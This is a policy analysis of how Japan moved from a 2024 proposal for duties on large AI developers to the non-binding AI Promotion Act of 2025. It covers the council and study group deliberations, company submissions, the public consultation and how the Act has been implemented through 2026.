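Some opposition doesn't appear in these statements. The Japan News' *Japan mulls regulating major AI developers amid growing concern over generative AI* (6 May 2024), an English version of a Yomiuri Shimbun report, reported that some people in the government opposed strict regulation because it could hinder innovation. The government therefore planned to build a consensus cautiously at the May meeting. PYMNTS's *Japan Considers Regulation of AI Developers*, a summary of the Nikkei report, described some people in the government as cautious about moving away from self-regulation. It added that companies such as Google had warned that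 excessive rules would stifle innovation and slow the adoption of generative AI.

Neither account identifies these people or their ministries, and apparently no published report does. METI is the obvious guess because it emphasizes guidelines and supports Japanese developers, but its public statements are also consistent with a ministry that only wanted to try the guidelines first.

Akiko Murakami, the head of AISI, expressed the clearest preference for guidelines of any named public official. At the April roundtable, she said that in her personal opinion the ideal was "not a law, but rather guidelines", which the government would update as the technology changed. She was concerned about the delay between passing a law and enforcing it. The May paper favoured co-regulation, which partly addresses that concern and might have given AISI the job of writing the detailed rules. Officials presented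 the idea seven weeks after Murakami expressed her doubts about legislation. She was in Seoul for an international AI summit on the day of the council's meeting.

The Yomiuri reported opposition to *strict* rules. The AI Strategy Team itself had warned against excessive regulation and detailed rules of conduct. Someone who opposed an equivalent of the EU's AI Act could still have accepted a short law that required a few developers to disclose how they manage risk. The reports don't show how many of the opponents would have accepted such a law.

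### Did the council decide to discuss regulation?

Most of the press coverage in May came before the meeting and relied on drafts or unnamed sources. Nikkei forecast a bill in 2025, and the PYMNTS summary reported that the government would include the planned regulation in its economic policy guidelines in June. The Yomiuri Shimbun, which saw a draft of the paper, was more cautious, saying that the policy "seems to be intended" to make developers share safety information with the government. The newspaper's inference was reasonable, but the final paper did not settle whether that was the aim.

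The day after the meeting, The Japan Times reported that the council "has decided" to discuss regulations, mainly for developers of generative AI, as early as that summer. It described the talks as covering legislation to work alongside the guidelines, with lower-risk developers, providers and users subject only to the guidelines. This division by risk matches the paper's grid, but reads more like a plan in the newspaper.

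The council's minutes contain no such decision and no summer date for discussing a law. Their only summer deadline is for the communications ministry's work on disinformation. Murai promised further study but set no deadline.

The minutes are a summary, so they could have left out something that an official said in the room or told reporters afterwards, but omitting a formal decision would be odd. The Cabinet Office's *第10回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024) recorded in one sentence that the members had adopted the proposal to create the study group as drafted, when the council approved it by circulating papers on 19 July. The most likely explanation is that officials told reporters what they expected to happen next and The Japan Times attributed it to the council. The newspaper was right about the timing, since the study group first met on 2 August.

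### "A small start"

Matsuo collected written comments from the council's members before the August meeting and read out a short summary. The papers submitted for the meeting all came from study group members, so there is no fuller signed version of the council members' comments.

He passed on three comments. One was a hope that the system would suit conditions in Japan and be in harmony with other countries' rules. Another was that Japan should strengthen itself by building up its ability to develop AI while promoting its use. The third, which came closest to supporting a law, was that Japan should keep the strengths of soft law but add rules that would let the government monitor AI and respond effectively to future risks and emergencies. According to this comment, a "small start" would be enough, as long as the measures did not come too late.

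After the main meeting, the members of both bodies continued the discussion without the ministers. The Cabinet Office's record, which does not name the speakers, begins with a longer comment that uses the same phrase and much of the same reasoning as Matsuo's summary, and is probably the original. The comment adds that the government should be able to monitor foreign companies properly, which was also the concern behind the LDP draft's two scenarios. It also describes the small start as a flexible foundation with legal backing, whereas Matsuo's summary refers only to "institutional measures".

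But the longer comment is also more tentative, and it leaves the decision open even though it is the council's strongest known argument for a law. Matsuo's summary calls the measures necessary. The longer comment asks the study group to keep in mind whether they might be necessary, and says the group should gather a range of opinions on whether legal rules are needed and how far they should go.

The argument is good, because the government can't write a statute in the middle of an emergency, and a modest power to ask developers for information would burden them little in the meantime. But such a small start may not be enough. A law that lets officials ask questions without the power to compel answers would not have helped in the emergency that the LDP's lawyers imagined, in which an American company deals first with the authorities that can punish it.

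## How did the question pass to a study group, and what came of it?

On 4 June 2024, thirteen days after the council discussed the officials' May paper, the cabinet adopted its innovation strategy for the year. The strategy's AI section (*統合イノベーション戦略 2024 AI パート 抜粋*, Cabinet Office, 2024) kept companies' voluntary efforts under the AI Guidelines for Business as the basis of Japanese policy. Under the strategy, the government would also examine its system in light of the risks and of how other countries combined soft and hard law. A new study group under the AI Strategy Council would begin that examination in the summer, using the May paper.

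The cabinet did not promise a bill, and it mentioned large models mainly as an area where American companies were strong and Japan had to catch up. The council's minutes list a draft of this text, marked as unpublished, among the papers for the 22 May meeting. That draft may have been the source for The Japan Times's report that talks on regulation would begin that summer.

### Fourteen members and four principles

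The AI Institutional Study Group (AI制度研究会) had 14 members. Matsuo chaired both it and the council, and his deputy was Akiko Murakami of AISI, who had said in April that she preferred guidelines to a law. The others included academics, lawyers, a consumer adviser, and people from Fujitsu, NTT, the business federation Keidanren and two industry associations. Two members, Keiji Tonomura and Naoto Ikegai, had helped write the LDP's draft law for large developers. Atsushi Okada of the council, who had also helped write it, attended some of the study group's meetings, so all three were well placed to argue for it.

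Prime Minister Kishida told the first meeting, on 2 August, that it was in effect the kickoff of the debate on Japan's AI system, including whether the country needed a law. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he set four principles:

1. Deal with risks while promoting innovation, taking the guidelines as the base and matching measures to the size of the risk.
2. Design a flexible system that can keep up with changes in technology and business.
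3. Make the system work with other countries' rules and follow international guidelines.
4. Have the government itself buy and use AI properly.

The first principle favours soft law, but a short statute requiring a few developers to report on their risks could have satisfied all four.

### Restraint and reporting

The most detailed proposal at the meeting came from a member, unnamed in the minutes, who thought the government should not regulate through a new law for now. The member also suggested a form of co-regulation, roughly the LDP draft without inspections and penalties. Developers of AI models would regularly report how they manage risk, as well as any serious incidents, and the state would monitor them. Companies that provide or use AI would remain under the laws of their sector, product standards and the guidelines.

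After the ministers left, another speaker urged restraint. The speaker had explained the AI Guidelines for Business to some foreign companies, which turned their attention elsewhere once they heard there was no penalty. The speaker said that the major companies did comply with soft law, but that Japan should also consider using hard law to make companies hand over information, and should reward careful companies, perhaps with certification or subsidies. This is only one person's experience, but it is more direct evidence about voluntary codes than anything in the May paper.

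Other members raised practical problems. One warned against setting a computing threshold, or regulating particular companies, without careful technical definitions. Another feared that nobody would have a reason to develop AI in Japan if its rules were stricter than those of the United States, and saw security and cybersecurity as the realistic areas for new rules. For risks that nobody can yet predict, this member suggested a law with a review clause or an expiry date.

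The study group had to consider what system Japan needed for AI in general, and the May paper's question about high-risk developers became one of many items. Much of the discussion was about other topics, such as investment scams on social media and AI that screens job applicants.

### What the companies said

The study group heard from 15 researchers, companies and other organisations at three meetings in August and September. Google, Microsoft and Meta appeared on 12 September. The 15 did not include OpenAI or any groups representing writers or artists.

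The study group's minutes, *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), show that the three American companies saw the question differently. Eunice Huang, who led Google's AI policy work in the Asia-Pacific region, wanted Japan to rely on existing laws and add rules only where the government found a gap. She favored regulating the final uses of AI. She accepted disclosure in principle, but said it had to take privacy and intellectual property into account.

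Microsoft's representative, Kojima, proposed a legal duty to notify the government of very high-risk models. To support this duty, the state would license the infrastructure used to train these models. A cloud company can see how much computation a customer uses without looking inside the model, so it could check whether a customer above the computation threshold had notified the government. Kojima conceded that computation might become a worse measure as small models improved, but thought it was the best available because the United States and the EU already used it.

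This would have given officials the information on model size they needed under the LDP draft. But it would have worked only for infrastructure that Japan could license, and American companies train most of their largest models elsewhere. Microsoft also stood to gain, since a large cloud company can bear the cost of a licence more easily than a small competitor.

Meta's representative, Omata, argued that developers should not be liable when someone downstream misuses their model. Meta releases its Llama models for others to download and modify, and Omata said this openness helps outsiders find and fix faults. A study group member later cautioned that an exemption for open-source models could leave a gap in the rules.

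NTT, the Japanese telecoms company, wanted to begin with soft law, collect cases of actual harm, and legislate where the cases showed a need. Several members said similar things at the end of the meeting. This approach is sensible for scams, which are frequent and individually small, but it works badly for rare and severe harms because the first case may be the disaster that the law ought to prevent.

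### The interim report

The study group did not meet again until 26 December. By then, the Cabinet Office had begun to write a bill. Its November 2024 briefing paper for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills, describes a law to promote AI research and use, with basic principles, a national strategy and a headquarters to carry it out. The paper's table of contents has no heading for regulating developers or for penalties. Officials had apparently chosen the type of law weeks before the study group discussed a draft of its report.

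The members had an hour to consider that draft on the morning of 26 December. According to *第5回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), one member said that penalties at this first stage would get people caught up in the details of the duties, and that a flexible law suited the pace of AI better. Others observed that companies were already adjusting to the EU's AI Act because it was the strictest. Japan may therefore get some of the benefit of European safety rules without imposing similar rules itself, but reports that developers file with the EU do not automatically reach the Japanese government.

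A joint meeting with the council approved the draft immediately afterwards. Shigeru Ishiba, who had succeeded Kishida as prime minister in October, told his ministers to submit a bill soon. Masaaki Taira, whose LDP project team had received the February draft, was now digital minister. His written statement, in *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), did not mention duties for developers.

In the interim report, which became final on 4 February 2025, the council and study group set a general test that the government should regulate by law only where it cannot expect companies to deal with a risk voluntarily. They did not separately assess a law for large developers or apply the test to the companies that train the largest models, so the report doesn't establish whether those companies' voluntary efforts are enough.

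They did discuss how other countries select models for regulation. They wrote that some models now perform well regardless of size, so Japan would have to examine which factors to use. This is a good reason not to copy the EU's threshold, but a weaker reason for having no duties at all, because the LDP draft and the May paper had both suggested looking at a model's purpose as well as its size.

The council and study group also argued that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new rule might make them hesitate to develop products it did not forbid. That may be true of a Japanese manufacturer, but it gives little reason to expect the same of Google or OpenAI. The council and study group wanted any new system to cover foreign companies as well, since they supply most of the generative AI that people use in Japan.

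They concluded that three government tasks needed a legal basis: issuing guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, finding out what companies were doing, and investigating serious incidents. All three would require cooperation from companies in Japan and abroad. The report argues that a law can influence companies even without penalties, by setting out their responsibilities. Large developers still came up when Matsuo summarised the draft for Ishiba. He said the government needed to follow what the main AI companies were doing, to deal with risks that included those of large general-purpose AI.

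A table in the report matches the risks of AI with the Japanese laws that cover them. It lists "none" for the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a human. During the public consultation, the electronics industry association JEITA suggested that any new law should concentrate on gaps of this kind, but the final report did not take up the suggestion.

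### 4,557 comments

The consultation ran from 27 December to 23 January. According to the government's summary of the results, 1,868 individuals submitted 4,217 comments, and 38 companies and other organisations submitted 340, for a total of 4,557.

Many individuals wanted regulation with penalties because they thought existing laws and guidelines had failed. They complained about deepfakes and about developers who trained models on copyrighted work without permission, and asked for a duty to disclose training data. Some also wanted rights holders to take part in the study group or its hearings. The organisations were more worried about excessive investigations and disclosure. SoftBank, however, asked for the same rules for domestic and foreign companies, since some foreign firms might enter legal grey areas if they judged the profit worth the risk of a penalty.

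The individuals chose to write in, so their comments do not measure public opinion. The interim report cites an international survey by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 77 per cent of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation and only 13 per cent thought current rules made it safe to use. But neither the comments nor the survey showed that people wanted the specific duties in the LDP draft. Many of the individuals asked for much more on copyright than the draft contained.

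Officials added examples of what the guidelines might cover, such as reducing inappropriate outputs and supporting suitable transparency about training data. On 4 February, they told the council and study group that none of the changes altered the report's substance (minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨*, 2025).

### What survived in the AI Promotion Act

The cabinet submitted the bill on 28 February 2025, and the Diet passed it in May. The table compares the two 2024 proposals with the new law, known for short as the AI Promotion Act, in Japanese Law Translation's English text (2025).

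| Element | LDP draft, February 2024 | May 2024 paper | AI Promotion Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | State designates developers by the scale and purpose of their models | Consider size, use and other factors | None; Article 7 applies to all businesses that develop, provide or use AI |
| Internal risk management | Arrangements for seven duties, including testing and security | Consider a duty to assess and reduce risks | No specific duty; government guidelines (Article 13) |
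| Reporting | Regular reports to the state or a body such as AISI | Consider a duty to disclose information; recipients partly unsettled | No regular or incident reports; businesses must cooperate with government measures (Article 7) |
| Inspection | Further reports and visits after neglect or an incident | None proposed for large developers | No power to enter premises; government studies harmful cases and gives guidance and advice (Article 16) |
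| Penalties | Fines and criminal penalties, amounts undecided | None proposed | None |
| Standards | Companies and industry associations write them | Government and industry write them together | Government issues guidelines that reflect international norms (Article 13) |
| Review | State reviews developers' reports and publishes the results | Regular review of the rules | Government reviews how the Act is working, with no deadline (supplementary Article 2) |

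The Act is closer to the May paper than to the LDP draft, but it omits the main idea the paper raised for discussion, a set of duties for high-risk developers. It is also a limited form of co-regulation, because the only firm duty it places on businesses is to cooperate.

That duty is still stronger than it may look. One Asia Lawyers, a network of law firms, points out in *日本の AI 法制* ("Japan's AI legislation", 2026) that businesses only have to "endeavour" to use AI actively, but "must" cooperate with government measures. The minister in charge told the lower house in April 2025 that the law also covers foreign companies that do business with people in Japan. If a company fails to cooperate, officials can give it guidance, and press reports suggest they might publish its name in some cases. A developer that values its reputation in Japan would probably answer officials' questions, but the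 Act gives them no way to force an answer.

### Why was the result so mild?

Habuka contrasts the interim report with the expectations of regulation in early 2024. The timing weakens the popular explanation that Japan changed course because Washington did. President Trump revoked the American order 25 days after the council and study group had approved their draft. Microsoft pointed out the revocation in the consultation, and officials updated the background section. Trump's election in November might have had some influence, but the Cabinet Office was already working on a promotion law that month. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI later still, in July 2026.

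Events abroad may better explain why the bill did not become stricter in 2025. The LDP lawyers' warning that Japan would be left behind became much less persuasive once the American reporting duty ended.

The government's one-page outline of the Act gives two reasons for legislating: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many citizens were uneasy about it. The interim report cites communications ministry figures showing that only 9.1 per cent of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46.3 per cent in the United States and 56.3 per cent in China. Among companies, 46.8 per cent used it at work, compared with 84.7 per cent in the United States. In a talk in September 2025, Shoji Watanabe attributed Japan's lag in development to too little investment and too few specialists, among other causes.

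These figures explain why the Act promotes AI, but not why it imposes no duties on large developers. The LDP was just as worried about falling behind when it asked for minimum legal duties in April 2024. A reporting duty on a few foreign companies would do little to stop Japanese office workers from using chatbots, unless those companies withdrew their products. Public unease is, if anything, a reason for more oversight.

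Japan's own caution about regulation explains the lack of inspections and penalties well, and it fits the dates better than the American election does. The cabinet put voluntary efforts first in June 2024. In August, Kishida took the guidelines as his starting point at a meeting where study group members urged caution about new law. All of this happened before the election, and hardly anyone in the study group had asked for inspections or penalties.

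The member who urged restraint in August wanted developers to report regularly, and Microsoft was willing to accept a notification duty in September. The published record does not explain why officials left both ideas out between September and December. The doubts about thresholds probably contributed, because a reporting duty needs some rule for deciding who must report. Officials may also have preferred a bill that business would support. At the December meeting, one member praised the draft for taking companies' activities into account and asked the government to listen to business when writing the law.

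### The Act in 2026

The Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025. It created the AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and the whole cabinet. On 19 December the headquarters adopted the guidelines that Article 13 requires. These non-binding guidelines recommend that developers and other businesses involve senior managers in overseeing AI, explain within reasonable limits where training data came from, assess the risk of criminal misuse, prepare for breakdowns, and consult the owners of data.

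The cabinet adopted the first basic plan for AI four days later and a second on 14 July 2026. In the second plan, it promised to make quicker use of the government's Article 16 powers to study and advise, and to keep reviewing the Act. One Asia Lawyers sees the current law as a first step towards stricter regulation. That is possible, but a government can review a law every year without adding duties, and the second plan is mainly about using AI to change how organisations work.

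When Diet committees approved the bill in 2025, they added resolutions telling the government to consider regulation in proportion to risk if existing laws and guidelines could not handle new dangers. They also told it not to burden companies with excessive investigations or disclosure, and the upper house committee asked officials to weigh the benefits of AI as well as its risks. The resolutions give a future minister political support for a stricter law but do not require one.

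Since February 2025, developers have been able to publish reports on how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, and 24 organisations had done so by December. This voluntary international scheme is the closest thing to the reporting that the LDP's lawyers wanted. The Diet committees wanted the government to use these reports for any reporting duties under Japanese law, so that companies would not have to report twice. California, where OpenAI, Google and Meta are based, went further with a transparency law for frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. One Asia Lawyers' survey of developments up to August 2026 mentions no Japanese bill that would impose similar duties.
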